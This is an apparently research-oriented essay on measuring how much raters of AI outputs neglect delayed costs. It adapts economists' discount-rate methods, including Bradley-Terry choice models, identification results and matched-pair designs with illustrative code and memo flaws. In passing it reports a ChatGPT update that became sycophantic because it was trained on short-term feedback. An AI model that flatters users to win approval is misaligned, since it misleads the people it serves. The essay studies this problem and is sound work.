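# Measuring the implied discount rate in AI preference data

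## Preference labels, delayed costs and the idea of an implied discount rate

Companies that build AI models train them partly on human judgments about which of two outputs is better. Take two scripts that a model might write for a shop owner who wants to combine the monthly price files of several suppliers. Both run, and today both produce the same correct table. Script A takes the price from the fifth column of each file, while script B looks for the column headed "price". In three months a supplier will insert a new column, script A will add up the wrong numbers, and the owner will lose four hours finding the fault and redoing the totals. A rater, meaning a person who judges AI outputs, has a few minutes to pick the better script. (The scripts and their costs are illustrative.)

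The four hours are a deferred cost, which is a cost of using an output that arises only after the output has been delivered and judged. Script A's reliance on the fifth column is a deferred-cost flaw, a defect that doesn't stop an output from working at delivery but causes a cost later. The four hours have no weight in raters' choices if they pick script A as often as script B, and some weight if they would accept a little extra trouble today to avoid the rework. The implied discount rate expresses that weight as a rate of impatience, assuming that delay is the only reason the later cost counts for less than the same cost today. Economists have calculated such rates from household purchases since the 1970s, but no published study seems to have estimated one from human labels on AI outputs.

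### How raters produce preference labels

A preference label records which of two outputs a rater chose. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows five ways developers collect these labels: a research interface in which the rater reads a whole conversation and scores two replies, side-by-side answers inside ChatGPT, public comparison sites that allow a tie, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and a choice among several generated images. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen output is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle. In practice nearly everyone discards the degree of preference and trains on pairs marked "chosen" and "rejected".

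The usual next step is a reward model, a second AI model that gives each output a score r. Developers fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that raters split evenly between the two responses, and a one-point lead for A means that they choose A about 73% of the time. The reward model then scores new responses in place of the raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the language model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them using reward signals and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI draws its signals from many sources, and for one update in April 2025 it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. Some developers skip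 the reward model and tune the language model directly on the pairs of responses that raters compared.

A label doesn't record why the rater chose one script over the other. If raters split evenly between the two scripts, training doesn't discourage the fifth-column habit. Training encourages the habit if script A is a few lines shorter and raters like short code.

Raters usually choose soon after they first see the outputs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who compared two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. Simply choosing between the two took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gathered 6,858 votes between pairs of AI-built websites, and kept a vote only if the user had spent between 60 seconds and ten minutes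 with the sites. They trained reward models on 20,160 earlier votes of the same kind, then used a reward model to train a model that writes websites. Users can find a dead button in ten minutes of clicking, but they can't find out how hard the site will be to change months later.

Programmers can vote even faster. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes an editor extension that shows two code completions and records a vote when the user accepts one, so the same keystroke casts the vote and inserts the code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reuses these votes but keeps only those for the second completion on the screen, because users might accept the first while barely looking at the second.

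Developers ask for judgments this early mostly for practical reasons. A delivery judgment, which a rater makes at handover without added information, takes one person a few minutes. A judgment after use requires someone to run the script for months and report back, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Paid annotators also normally have no shop or suppliers to use the script with. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as relying mostly on "immediate assessments of isolated interactions". OpenAI conceded a version of this problem after withdrawing the April 2025 update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Although flattery and brittle code are different failings, a quick thumbs-up can reward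 both.

Other researchers have suspected raters of short-sightedness without measuring it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists myopia among the human biases that could influence raters. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) write that annotators may neglect longer-term consequences, and propose a method that reduces the influence of labels that a language model judges likely to be biased. They tested it on labels they made themselves, in which the biased answer won three times out of four by default, so their results don't show how much real raters neglect delayed costs.

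### Three discount functions

Expressing neglect of delayed costs as a rate requires a discount function, d(t). This is the weight a person gives to a known, certain cost when only its delay, t, affects that weight. An immediate cost has full weight, so d(0) = 1.

Exponential discounting reduces the weight on an outcome by the same fraction for each extra month of delay. At a monthly rate r, an outcome t months away has weight 1/(1+r)^t, which economists often write as δ^t, with δ = 1/(1+r). Hyperbolic discounting uses 1/(1+kt), which drops steeply at first and then flattens. With k = 0.5 per month, the weight falls by a third over the first month, but by only about 9% from month 8 to month 9.

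The beta-delta model produces a similar shape with two simpler factors. It multiplies every future cost once by β, and then by δ for each period of delay. Economists use the term present bias for the extra weight on the present beyond what a constant discount rate would give. Collins, in *Present bias*, uses β = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, and the table applies those values to the owner's four hours, counting time in months. All the parameters are illustrative, and they describe a very impatient person.

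| Discount function | d(t) | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 8 months | Four hours of rework in three months count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | δ^t | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 2.9 hours today |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 | 1/(1+kt) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.6 hours today |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.75, δ = 0.9 | βδ^t for t > 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 2.2 hours today |

The choice of discount function matters most when a date is near. Suppose the owner learns of the flaw in March and can spend either three hours repairing it on 1 June or four hours on 1 July. In March, an exponential discounter weighs the June repair at 2.19 hours and the July repair at 2.62, and so plans for June. On 1 June the figures are 3 and 3.6, and the plan doesn't change, because under exponential discounting the ratio between the two figures stays the same as both dates approach.

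A hyperbolic discounter also plans in March to do the repair in June, because the three hours in June then count as 1.20 and the four hours in July as 1.33. On 1 June, the three hours count in full and the four hours count as 2.67, so the owner puts the repair off. The beta-delta owner does the same, weighing the two repairs at 1.64 and 1.97 hours in March and at 3 and 2.70 hours on 1 June. Neither the script nor the repair has changed, so a rater may change their mind between delivery and a later date without having learned anything new about the output.

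Some of this notation has other uses in AI training. Reinforcement learning has a discount factor, γ, which Lambert describes in *The Nature of Preferences* as a multiplier that re-weights future rewards. Engineers choose it as part of the training method, and it does not measure a rater's patience. Horter and colleagues use β for how consistently a rater picks the output with the higher reward, which is unrelated to the β of present bias.

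### Rates that economists inferred from purchases

The idea of an implied discount rate comes from research on appliances and cars. A buyer who chooses an efficient machine pays more upfront to save on running costs later, so the purchase shows how much the buyer values later savings relative to money today.

Hausman (1979), in *Individual discount rates and the purchase and utilization of energy-using durables*, studied 65 American households that bought room air conditioners in 1975 and 1976. Almost every unit on sale carried a tag showing its energy efficiency, so buyers could in principle work out the running cost. Hausman modelled their choice between low-, medium- and high-efficiency units and found that an extra dollar of purchase price deterred them as much as about 23 cents a year in extra running costs.

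A perfectly patient buyer would spread that dollar over the machine's life, about ten years on average, for a cost of 10 cents a year. Raising that to 23 cents takes a discount rate of 26.4% a year.

The figure depends on the assumptions. It falls to 24.1% using the median lifetime of eight and a half years instead of the mean, and it fell to 14.8% when Hausman allowed efficient models to last longer than cheap ones. The article's abstract gives "about 20 percent". Income made a larger difference. The implied rate ranged from 89% in the poorest group to 5.1% in the richest, but those groups had six and three households respectively, and Hausman warned against relying on them.

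Gately (1980), in a comment on Hausman's article, made similar estimates for refrigerators and got much higher rates, between 45% and 300% a year. People seem much less impatient when asked about money. Richard Newell and Juha Siikamäki offered 1,200 American homeowners hypothetical choices between $1,000 at once and a larger sum in a year. NBER's *Individual Discount Rates and Energy-Efficient Purchasing* reports that roughly half of them had a discount rate of 11% or lower. The comparison is loose because these were different people in different decades, but it is hard to believe that impatience alone explains a range from 11% to 300%.

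Another weakness of purchase data is that economists cannot see everything the buyer saw. An efficient refrigerator may also be quieter or better made. Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2021), in *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, found a case in which the stated running cost changed but the product stayed the same. In November 2012, after an audit by the US Environmental Protection Agency, Hyundai and Kia admitted that they had overstated the fuel economy of 13 models by one to six miles per gallon. The correction affected 1.6 million vehicles, and new cars on dealers' lots got new labels.

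In a 2019 working paper, Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem compared the prices of the affected models before and after the announcement with those of models whose ratings had not changed. They found a fall of 1.2%, or about $294 a car. Buyers should have expected to pay far more than that for the extra fuel. In the published version, buyers were indifferent between $1.00 in future fuel costs and $0.16 to $0.39 in purchase price. The researchers had already discounted the fuel costs at 4% a year, so this gap is in addition to ordinary discounting.

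Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to other buyers. Several studies based on changes in gasoline prices or on odometer readings find that car buyers count future fuel costs almost in full. Gillingham and colleagues argue that some of those results are too high because of how the researchers averaged over different cars. They also acknowledge that a wide enough set of assumptions about driving, fuel prices and interest rates could move their own estimate anywhere from zero to one. Under the literature's usual assumptions, it stays almost entirely below one half.

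### The rate as a residual

An economist can report the same neglect in two ways. One is to fix the discount rate at something ordinary, such as 4%, and state how many cents on the dollar buyers seem to count. The other is to assume that buyers count every cent and solve for the discount rate that would explain their choices, as Hausman did. By the working paper's estimate, the second method would give a rate of about 80% a year for the restated cars. Gillingham and colleagues call the choice between the two mostly a matter of exposition, and they use "myopia" for any behavior that could lead buyers to undervalue fuel.

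The implied rate is therefore a residual, what remains after the analyst accounts for prices, lifetimes and expected use. It includes every other reason to neglect a later cost. A car buyer may not read the label, or may distrust it, get the arithmetic wrong or be unable to borrow the extra money for a car that costs less to run. All of these look like impatience in the sales data. In experiments, researchers can tell buyers the running cost before they choose, which can separate some of these causes from the rest.

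With AI outputs the residual could be larger still. Suppose, for illustration, that raters split evenly between script A and a version of script B that takes an extra hour to set up today. Four hours of rework in three months then count the same as one hour now. The deferred-cost weight, which is how much a later cost counts in raters' choices as a fraction of the same cost now, is 0.25. If delay were the only reason for the lower weight, the implied rate would be 59% a month, or about 25,500% a year compounded.

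Hardly anyone is that impatient, and other explanations fit the choice equally well. A perfectly patient rater would make the same choice if they saw a one-in-four chance of the supplier changing its files, or if they expected next season's AI model to cut the repair to a single hour. A rater who never notices that script A depends on the fifth column gives the rework zero weight, which no finite discount rate can match.

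## What a choice between two outputs can reveal about discounting

Impatience, doubt about the supplier and failure to notice the flaw could each explain a weight of 0.25 on the four hours of rework. A researcher needs a model of the choice before trying to tell these explanations apart.

### The choice model

Let ΔV be script A's advantage at delivery, in hours of the rater's time, and let ΔC be the extra cost that script A causes later, also in hours. The deferred-cost weight, w, converts later hours into present ones, so script A's net advantage is ΔV − w·ΔC. The chance that a rater chooses script A is a logistic function of that advantage:

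P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−s(ΔV − w·ΔC))

The number s describes how consistently raters choose the output with the larger net advantage. When s is near zero, they choose almost at random. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section, with the difference in scores split into a present part and a later part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes Bradley-Terry reward learning as a binary logit, a model economists use for choices between two options. Much of what economists know about inferring patience from choices therefore carries over to preference labels.

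If script B takes an hour longer to set up, ΔV is 1 and ΔC is 4. An even split means that the net advantage is zero, so 1 − 4w = 0 and w = 0.25, whatever the value of s. Any other split requires a value for s. If 60% of raters choose script A, w is 0.15 when s = 1 and 0.20 when s = 2. Researchers can find s from pairs with no later cost: if 73% of raters prefer a script that saves an hour of set-up and is otherwise the same, s is 1 per hour. (These numbers, like all those built on the two scripts, are illustrative.)

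The weight itself has at least four parts:

w = n × p × a × d(t)

Here n is the share of raters who notice the flaw, p is how likely they think it is to waste someone's time later, and a is how much they care about an hour of that person's time compared with an hour of their own. Only the discount function, d(t), measures impatience. The shop owner has a = 1, while a paid annotator who will never run either script may have a much lower a. If n = 0.5, p = 0.8, a = 0.7 and d(t) = 0.9, the product is about 0.25, even though these raters are fairly patient.

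Multiplying the four parts is a simplification, because each rater either notices the flaw or doesn't, and averaging the two groups' choices gives a different result from averaging their weights. Suppose the scripts are equally good at delivery, s = 1, and the half of raters who notice the flaw give the rework a weight of 0.8. Only 4% of them choose script A, against 50% of the others, for an overall share of 27%. A model with a single weight would give w = 0.25 for that share, whereas multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The model's estimate is lower because nearly everyone who noticed the flaw already chose script B, so a stronger dislike of the rework would add few votes for B.

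The parts can also affect one another. A rater who doesn't care about the shop owner has little reason to look for flaws, and a distant cost may seem less likely as well as less pressing. If the owner has a 5% chance each month of abandoning the script, p shrinks by 5% for each month of delay, just as d(t) would under exponential discounting, so comparing choices at different delays can't separate falling probability from discounting. The researcher has to tell raters that the cost is certain, or ask them how likely they think it is.

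### Converting a weight into a rate

If delay were the only reason for the lower weight, the implied discount rate would be

ρ = −ln(w) / t

with t in years. This is a continuous rate, meaning that the weight after t years is e^−ρt. Continuous rates look smaller than compounded ones: the earlier figure of 25,500% a year becomes about 555%.

A weight of 0.4 on a cost six months away implies a discount rate of about 183% a year, and the same weight on a cost one week away implies about 4,800%. If only half the raters noticed the flaw, the discount function is 0.8 (0.4 divided by 0.5), and the six-month rate falls to about 45%.

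| Delay before the cost | Annual rate if delay explains the whole weight of 0.4 | Annual rate if half the raters missed the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 4,800% | 1,200% |
| One month | 1,100% | 270% |
| Six months | 183% | 45% |
| Two years | 46% | 11% |

All these figures are illustrative. Correcting for unnoticed flaws removes about three-quarters of the rate at every delay, so an estimate made without measuring n separately could be badly wrong. Researchers should also report the weight and the delay next to any rate, since a figure like 4,800% may be due almost entirely to a short delay.

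Comparing costs at different delays helps show whether impatience is the right explanation. Someone who discounts at a constant 183% a year would give a cost one week away a weight of 0.97. If raters give it 0.4, the same as a cost six months away, the length of the delay probably explains little of either figure. Raters who overlook flaws would produce this pattern, and so would raters with strong present bias, because β multiplies every later cost by the same factor.

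### Why choices alone do not fix a discount factor

So far the researcher has known script A's advantage at delivery. Suppose instead that raters value its brevity at an unknown u hours and split evenly between the two scripts. Then u = 4w. Raters who ignore the rework and don't care about brevity fit this equation (w = 0, u = 0), but so do raters who count the rework in full and value brevity at four hours (w = 1, u = 4), and the researcher can't tell them apart by collecting more labels on the same pair.

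Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who choose repeatedly when each choice affects what they face next. For example, a farmer decides each spring whether to plant corn, and this year's crop affects next year's field. Rust proved in 1994 that such choices alone do not determine the discount factor, and Magnac and Thesmar proved a related result in 2002. For any discount factor of at least zero and less than one, an analyst can find payoffs that reproduce the observed choices exactly.

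Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the payoff of each action equals the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. These payoffs fit the choices perfectly. They also make the expected value of every future situation zero, so the discount factor multiplies zero and can take any value without changing the fit.

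Most preference data leave an analyst in this position. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically contain prompts, candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. These fields don't give the size or date of a later cost, or the value of the output at delivery. Economists without better data have usually assumed a discount factor. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) report in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, and that studies that estimate it often find lower values.

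The alternative is to find something that changes a person's future payoffs without changing their present ones. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, call this an exclusion restriction. One of their examples is American prescription drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of the price of drugs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then 100% until it reached $5,726. A prescription therefore costs a patient the same today at $1,000 of spending as at $2,400, but at $2,400 it leaves the patient much closer to paying full price. Patients who ignore the future cut back only after they cross $2,510, while those who look ahead cut back earlier, and the size of that early cutback carries information about their discount factor.

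Abbring and Daljord prove that one exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set, though not always to a single value, if the analyst rules out values very close to one. In one of their numerical examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices equally well. This can happen because a person who cares little about the future may respond as strongly to a large change in their prospects as a person who cares more does to a smaller one. The size of the change also depends on the discount factor, because it includes all later consequences.

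AI outputs could create the same ambiguity if their later effects alternate between gains and losses. For example, a script might save four hours today, lose thirteen next month and save ten the month after. If raters split evenly between it and a script with none of these effects, their monthly discount factor could be either 0.5 or 0.8, since both make 4 − 13δ + 10δ² equal to zero. Abbring and Daljord show that the number of possible values has a limit when a choice stops affecting the person's situation after a set number of periods. If its effects wear off after one period, only one value is possible.

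In an experiment on AI outputs, an exclusion restriction means using a matched pair of outputs for the same request that differ only in one deferred-cost flaw. If raters can see any other difference, such as length, ΔV becomes unknown again. A single cost on a single date is also better than a mix of costs and savings, because a given value of d(t) then corresponds to only one discount rate.

Varying the amount of rework tests the model. If a weight of 0.25 fits choices about four hours of rework, it should also predict choices about two hours and eight. Abbring and Daljord similarly argue that exclusion restrictions in general make it possible for data on choices to contradict the economists' model, which no such data could do otherwise.

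Researchers who can't hold everything else equal may still be able to narrow the discounting to a range. Hao and colleagues analyzed crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For fields where corn followed corn about 40% of the time, they added the assumption that payoffs rise with market profitability and found that the discount factor had to lie between 0.681 and 0.848. Similarly, a researcher who knew only that script A's advantage at delivery was worth between half an hour and two hours could conclude from an even split that w lies between 0.125 and 0.5.

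Another possibility is to compare people with different levels of patience. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that share goals but plan over different horizons. In its experiments with more than two such agents, usually only a small set of discount factors fit everyone's behavior. This would be hard to apply to raters, who also differ in taste. Some like short code more than others do.

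### Separating present bias from steady discounting

Present bias adds another unknown, β, alongside the discount factor δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) show in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that separating β from δ requires at least two exclusion restrictions and at least three periods. With only two periods, every choice involves a tradeoff between the present and the same future date, so it reveals only the product βδ.

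In a study of raters, the three dates could be immediately after handover, one month later and two months later. The product m = n × p × a is the weight that remains after noticing, belief and concern for whoever bears the consequences. The weights at the three dates are m, mβδ and mβδ². With m = 0.5, β = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, they are 0.5, 0.3375 and about 0.304. Dividing the two-month weight by the one-month weight gives δ, and dividing the one-month weight by the immediate weight gives βδ.

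This calculation must include the immediate harm, because without it m and β appear only as a product, and raters who overlook half of all flaws look the same as raters with β = 0.5. The flaw that causes the immediate harm must also be as hard to notice as the others, or m will differ between dates.

Small errors in the two-month weight can change the estimates of β and δ a good deal. If the weight were 0.32, δ would be 0.95 and β would be 0.71. If it were 0.28, δ would be 0.83 and β would be 0.81. The product βδ is 0.675 in both cases. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues could also estimate the product precisely but not β and δ separately, because the two are almost interchangeable in the equations.

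They also describe a study of margarine purchases that used the prices of rival brands as the excluded variable. A rival's price today doesn't affect how much a shopper enjoys the brand they buy, but it can affect what they expect to pay in future. An earlier analysis of these data, which didn't model present bias, found a weekly discount factor of 0.41. This is equivalent to a continuous rate of about 4,600% a year, which is hard to believe as a measure of pure impatience.

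Abbring and colleagues suggest designing studies more directly around preference reversals. In Richard Thaler's classic example, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. With AI outputs, a preference reversal occurs when a rater prefers one of two outputs at first and the other when judging them again. To attribute the reversal to present bias, the researcher must make sure the rater hasn't learned anything new about the outputs between the two judgments.

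### Raters who do or do not foresee their own reversals

Two people with the same discount function may choose differently if only one of them foresees a later change of mind. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, with d(t) = 1/(1+t).

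Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, more than the zero from going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A resolute person exercises anyway. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated person predicts this and never buys it.

Suppose the beta-delta shop owner from the previous section is choosing between two scripts in March. Script A will need a repair that would take three hours on 1 June, but the owner would put it off and spend four hours on 1 July. Script B avoids the problem but takes 1.8 hours longer to set up in March. A naive owner expects to do the repair in June, which counts as 1.64 hours in March, and picks script A. A sophisticated owner expects to delay until July, which counts as 1.97 hours, and picks script B. The two owners produce opposite labels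 even though they have the same discount function. An experiment should therefore fix the date and size of the cost so that raters can't plan around it, or ask raters what they expect to do.

Skalse and Abate also prove a more general result about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's payoffs from their behavior. Even unlimited data on how someone behaves under one discount function can leave their payoffs too ambiguous to determine what they should do under another. In nearly every environment Skalse and Abate consider, this happens whenever the two functions give the next step a different relative weight. For any true set of payoffs, another set produces the same behavior under hyperbolic discounting but different best behavior under exponential discounting.

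This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct preference data for impatience. A developer might infer payoffs from the choices of hyperbolic raters and train a model to pursue them more patiently, but the inferred payoffs could lead to the wrong plan. The theorem shows that misleading payoffs exist, though a particular method won't necessarily produce them. A researcher can avoid much of the ambiguity by stating the costs in hours instead of inferring them, but still has to check that raters treat four hours as twice as bad as two.

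### How preference-learning models treat discounting

The discount factor γ from reinforcement learning also appears in models that learn rewards from human comparisons. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two accounts of how people judge short clips of an agent carrying out a task. Under the partial-return model, people add up the rewards within each clip. Under the regret model, they judge how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best available.

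Knox and colleagues write out discounted versions of both. For partial return, the chance of preferring clip 1 is a logistic function of the difference between two discounted sums:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(Σγ^t·r₁(t) − Σγ^t·r₂(t))

For most of the article, however, they set γ to 1, which gives later rewards full weight. They are skeptical of fixing a lower value because people generally don't discount exponentially, and they say the subject still lacks a rigorous treatment.

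Later work uses discounting for other purposes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses γ = 0.999 to keep a calculation from reaching negative infinity. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a γ between 0 and 1 when adding up predicted rewards within a clip. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) applies decay across the tokens, or word fragments, of a language model's answer. None of these papers discounts over the time between the delivery of an output and a later consequence.

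Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models treat a whole response as a single step. The partial-return sum then contains only the reward at t = 0, whose weight is γ⁰ = 1. Changing γ has no effect on the predicted choices, so no number of labels can reveal its value. To estimate a discount function, a researcher has to add the later cost as a separate term with its own date, as in the choice model above.

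The regret model accounts for what happens after a clip ends. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding toward a brick wall that it hasn't yet hit with a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car scores higher on partial return because its crash lies outside the clip, but the second scores better on regret. Knox and colleagues also collected preferences from Mechanical Turk workers about a simulated delivery task, and the regret model predicted them better than partial return did.

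Knox and colleagues also prove that the regret model is identifiable when the discount factor is unknown, given unlimited labels on every possible pair of clips. Identifiable here means that the learned reward and discount factor lead to the same best behavior as the true ones, though the learned discount factor may differ from the rater's own. The regret model also assumes that people recognize poor decisions, which amounts to setting n = 1. They acknowledge that this is less realistic where people have less expertise. For example, a rater who doesn't realize that a supplier might insert a new column would see nothing to regret in script A.

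## Building pairs of outputs that differ only in a later cost

Matched pairs, which differ only in one flaw with a later cost, rarely arise on their own. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The AI versions had roughly half as many lines and branches. If a rater preferred one version, a researcher couldn't tell whether the reason was length, style or a later cost.

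Researchers therefore have to build the pairs themselves. No published study seems to have done this for deferred costs, but most of the steps have precedents in work with other aims. In order, they are:

1. Choose a type of flaw that costs something later.
2. Start from a sound output.
3. Insert the flaw and change nothing else.
4. Confirm that both versions pass the same checks at delivery.
5. Equalize length, style and the explanation that comes with the output.
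6. Measure the later cost by having people work with both versions.

### Choosing a flaw

Someone must be able to measure the flaw's cost later. A careful rater must also be able to see the flaw at delivery, or every rater will give it zero weight.

Ideally the flaw is also one that AI models often produce and that causes people problems in practice. The evidence on those problems is mixed. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files that AI coding agents had created in 100 GitHub repositories with 508 human-written files from the same repositories. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits, or saved changes, as the human-written ones. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 12% of the changes to agents' files and 17% of the changes to human-written files.

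Sawada and colleagues warn against reading this apparently reassuring result as proof of quality. Developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, and some of the files may not be in use. Commit counts also don't measure how long each change took. People made 83% of the later changes to the agents' files, so any extra time per change fell mostly on them.

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3.52 million code changes that Google developers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. In C++, AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, and reviewers opened 1.92 times as many comment threads that the programmer had to resolve before submitting. Those costs fall around the time of delivery. Afterwards, developers reverted AI-generated changes at about 0.9 times the human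 rate.

Over the year, the adjusted computing cost of functions written mostly by AI grew to about 1.31 times its starting level, and their memory use grew to 1.36 times. For functions written mostly by people, both grew to 1.25 times. Tran and colleagues link this difference to habits such as copying data where the program could move it. Warnings about needless copying and memory allocation were 1.39 times as frequent in AI-generated code. The comparison is observational, and AI and people may have written different kinds of functions. Even so, needless copying is a good candidate for a matched pair, because the program still gives the right answer and the cost comes later.

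Duplicated code is another candidate. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, found new duplication in 9 of 39 solutions that programmers wrote with AI help, and in 4 of 37 written without it. The counts are small, but the flaw seems common enough to study.

Evidence about other flaws is harder to use. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found reports of both improvements and risks, but the researchers had measured quality in very different ways. One common measure is static analysis, in which a program scans code for patterns that tend to cause trouble. Improta and colleagues relied on it, and Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to use it to compare agents' repairs of old software issues with people's. A static-analysis warning can help a researcher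 pick a flaw, but it doesn't show how many hours people will lose because of it.

### A setting copied into three files

Suppose the shop owner asks for free delivery on orders of $50 or more. The sound version stores the minimum once, in the checkout file, and the other two files import it. (The code and all the figures for it are illustrative.)

```python
# checkout.py
FREE_DELIVERY_MINIMUM = 50

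def delivery_fee(total):
    return 0 if total >= FREE_DELIVERY_MINIMUM else 6

# basket.py
from checkout import FREE_DELIVERY_MINIMUM

def amount_to_go(total):
    return max(0, FREE_DELIVERY_MINIMUM - total)

# refunds.py
from checkout import FREE_DELIVERY_MINIMUM

def keeps_free_delivery(total, refund):
    return total - refund >= FREE_DELIVERY_MINIMUM
```

To insert the flaw, the researcher replaces each of the two import lines with `FREE_DELIVERY_MINIMUM = 50`. The number now appears in three files. The functions haven't changed, and the two versions have the same number of lines.

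The researcher then runs both versions on the same orders. A $49 order should incur the $6 delivery fee and be $1 short of free delivery, a $50 order should have no delivery fee, and a $60 order should no longer qualify for free delivery after a $15 refund. Both versions come with the same message: "Orders of $50 or more now get free delivery." If one message also mentioned a shared setting, raters could prefer that version without looking at the code.

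Raters might still have a reason to prefer one version today. For example, some programmers may dislike it when one file imports from another. To check, the researcher can ask a separate group to compare the versions for a one-day sale, after which the owner will delete the code. Nobody will change the minimum later, so this group should split evenly if neither version has an advantage at delivery. If 55% of them choose the flawed version and s is 1 per hour, its advantage at delivery is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. The researcher can then redesign the pair or enter the 12 minutes as ΔV.

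Three months later, the owner raises the minimum for free delivery to $60. In the sound version, a developer changes one number. In the flawed version, if the developer changes only the checkout file, the basket still shows a customer with $55 of goods that they qualify for free delivery, but the checkout charges them $6 for it.

### A memo with an unsupported figure

The same procedure works for writing. Suppose the owner wants a one-page memo for the bank about opening on Sundays, and attaches the town council's spring count of passers-by. Sunday opening will pay if at least 1,500 people pass the shop. The sound memo says that about 1,900 people pass each Sunday, according to the council's spring count. The flawed memo says that about 2,100 people pass each Sunday, according to the council's summer count. There was no summer count. (This example is also constructed.)

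The two sentences have the same form and nearly the same length, and the rest of the memo is identical. Both figures exceed 1,500 so that the recommendation is the same. If the invented figure led the owner to a bad decision, the later cost would include the losses from that decision, which are hard to measure and could occur at any time.

At delivery, the researcher checks spelling, layout and arithmetic, and confirms that the recommendation follows from the figure. A rater can still find the problem by opening the attachment, just as a programmer can by reading the first line of each file. When the bank asks for the source two months later, the owner can simply forward the attachment if the memo is sound, but if it is flawed, the owner has to search for a count that doesn't exist, then correct and resend the memo.

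The closest published precedent is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In one pair about exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that it helps with weight and supports health. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that differed in vagueness or jargon. A vague answer could easily waste the reader's time later, but the study measured only preferences.

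### Pricing the flaw

A researcher can measure how much time a flaw adds to later work by randomly assigning other developers the version with the flaw or the one without it, giving them all the same follow-on change, and comparing how long they take. The best available template for such a trial is a study by Borg and colleagues with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI help and some without. In the second, new participants extended those solutions without AI. According to Borg and colleagues, earlier studies had not followed up with a second developer.

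The 75 people who completed the second phase took a median of 136 minutes on code from AI-assisted programmers and 173 minutes on the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on the AI-assisted code. The trial therefore found no evidence that AI-assisted code was harder to extend, though it could have missed a moderate slowdown. The two sets of code also differed in many ways, so the 37-minute gap can't be attributed to any one flaw. If every developer started from one of two versions that differed only in a single flaw, the gap would estimate how much time that flaw adds.

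Measuring how much time a flaw adds takes many developers. Borg and colleagues had calculated that 128 developers in the second phase would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With 75 developers the chance was about 57%, and for a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation it was 17%. If completion times had a standard deviation of 100 minutes, detecting a flaw that added 34 minutes would require about 270 developers. A researcher could use fewer by giving each developer several tasks, some with the flawed version and some with the sound one, so that each person's speed affects both sides of the comparison.

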